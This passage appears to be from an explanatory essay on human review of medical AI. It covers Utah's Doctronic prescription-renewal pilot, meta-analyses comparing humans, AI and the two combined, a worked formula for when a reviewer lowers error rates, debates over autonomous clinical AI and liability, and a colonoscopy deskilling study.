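After about three months, the office reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incident and had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit. ABC News reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July and that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon.

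Doctronic's executives would not tell the reporter whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The federal exemption would be hard to claim because the FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device. Doctronic considers its AI part of medical practice, which the states regulate. By October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) had also described pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

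### When a reviewer improves on the AI

If the physician's review makes the results worse, removing her would be safer. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, is the largest analysis of this question and pools 106 experiments. It expresses each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average results divided by the standard deviation of the results.

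People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than both when people alone were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation (*g* = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, which involved identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

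There is also an arithmetical reason. If a person reviews every case, she lowers the error rate only if

*e* · *d* > (1 − *e*) · *h*

where *e* is the AI's error rate, *d* the share of errors she corrects and *h* the share of correct outputs she spoils. The French mammography experiment gave a *d* of 48% and an *h* of about 5%. The table applies these values to AI systems of different accuracy.

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct outputs spoiled per 1,000 cases | Error rate after review |
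|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 119 | 39 | 17% |
| 10% | 48 | 47 | 10% |
| 5% | 24 | 49 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 5 | 51 | 5.6% |

A reviewer who improves a poor model's results will worsen a good model's, because the good model produces few errors for her to correct and many correct outputs for her to spoil. In practice, *d* and *h* would change as the model improves. She may overrule it less often, which would spoil fewer correct outputs but also miss more of its errors.

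The calculation is also the best argument for selective review. In the earlier invented routing example, the AI was wrong on 5% of all cases but on 17.5% of those it sent to a reviewer. A reviewer with the French values would raise the error rate if she checked every case but lower it if she checked only the routed ones.

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. The pooled result is therefore good evidence about people who review an AI's answers in general, but weak evidence about people who review only the doubtful ones.

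A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies had a similar but weaker result. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that clinicians with AI did not outperform the AI alone, or the better of clinician or AI working alone. This gives no reason to expect that adding a clinician improves diagnoses, but it does not show that adding one makes diagnoses less accurate.

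The experiments in the 2024 analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them used a large language model, and better systems have since replaced most of the AI they tested. The effect sizes should not be applied to current models. The pattern probably still holds, because it follows partly from arithmetic, and as AI improves, reviewers have little to add on more tasks. However, physicians may learn to use language models better than the participants did, many of whom were new to the technology.

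### The argument for letting AI work alone

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argued that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI, in five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect that physicians who try to correct the AI will make its results worse.

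In one comparison they cite, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, against 76% for physicians who used it. They blame algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), this aversion appears in 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. The NHS panels may have shown it when they overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer, although many of those decisions were defensible.

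The case against keeping human review is strongest where a task has a clear right answer and AI far outperforms people. It is weaker for hospitals, because nearly all the data come from written cases and simulated patients. In one comparison, physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) acknowledges that AI alone can outperform people who have access to it, but says such tests do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

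One of the few results from real patients comes from a 2023 trial in type 2 diabetes. Patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. However, adjusting a dose is a much narrower task than finding out why a patient is breathless.

Emanuel and colleagues also set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is a reasonable way to judge current AI, but most of the 106 experiments they rely on are even older. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Radiology also supplies most of the evidence on routing by uncertainty. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in autonomous care. Neal Khosla runs the AI clinic company Curai Health, and Vinod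 Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

Critics of required human review have one main reply to the lack of clinical evidence, and it is their best: the rules prevent anyone from collecting it. Liability law, regulation and payment systems are all designed around a supervising clinician, so hospitals can hardly test unsupervised AI on patients. Utah's pilot is interesting partly because it removes some of these obstacles for a fairly low-risk task.

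### The argument that review protects developers more than patients

In a 2026 BMJ article, *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to the same safeguard for a different reason. They describe a specialist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that an AI tool has flagged as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

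The doctor carries the risk of each decision made with a tool that the developer built. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who have neither the time nor the insight into the software to be the final check on it. The same pressure led the two radiologists in the aneurysm study to follow up AI findings they doubted, for fear of a later lawsuit.

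Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) agree. In *Who's really in the loop?*, they call such oversight symbolic reassurance because time pressure and automation bias reduce it to quick approvals. The US research agency AHRQ also warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model is rarely wrong, which would lower *d* just when errors are hardest to find.

None of this means that removing the clinician would be safer. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a proposal to make review effective by giving clinicians knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Hospitals could supply all four, but doing so would use staff time that many hoped AI would save.

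### The defence of physician judgment

Professional bodies answer that care involves more than the tasks in these tests. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. His argument is about what patients want, not whether a doctor or a model would diagnose the chest pain more accurately.

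The American College of Physicians (2026) argues in its letter on the Utah pilot that a refill request may be when a physician discovers that a disease is getting worse. It also argues that agreement between the AI and its reviewers is not enough to prove safety, since both may miss the same problem. The college wants independent evidence on missed problems, medication errors and effects on different groups of patients before any renewal goes out without a physician's prior approval.

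It also warns that physicians may trust AI too much. That risk is a good reason to test the software, but it weakens the case for relying on physicians to correct the software's errors. The defence would be more convincing with data on how many dangerous renewals physicians stop, both with the AI and in ordinary practice, where some physicians approve requests from a queue.

Accountability does not depend on accuracy in the same way. A patient can complain about a physician, sue her or ask her to explain a decision, and a licensing board can stop her from practising. An AI system needs some equivalent before it works alone. According to Axios, Emanuel, Alon Bergman and Robert Wachter have proposed licensing autonomous clinical AI in a similar way to doctors. Wachter has argued that the best care will come from physicians working with AI, so people who disagree about keeping human review can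 still agree on what AI should have to prove.

### Loss of skill

Both sides also appeal to deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to help find polyps. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

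The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is worrying because the 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark polyps, and so searched less actively without it.

But the study was observational, and the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had without it before. This difference could be due to chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors less time. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect grows or fades with practice.

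Emanuel and colleagues cite deskilling as one reason physicians will fall further behind AI. It is equally a reason to be cautious about depending on AI, since a hospital needs people who can take over when the software fails or abstains. Selective review could worsen deskilling, because a radiologist who sees only uncertain exams gets less practice on ordinary ones.

If reviewers in the invented routing example corrected 60% of errors instead of 80%, the remaining error would rise from 2.5% to 3.2%, even with the same model. Manufacturers of injectable medicines guard against such a decline by retesting their inspectors on known defects at least once a year. Hospitals could similarly test clinicians by regularly having them assess cases with known outcomes without using AI.
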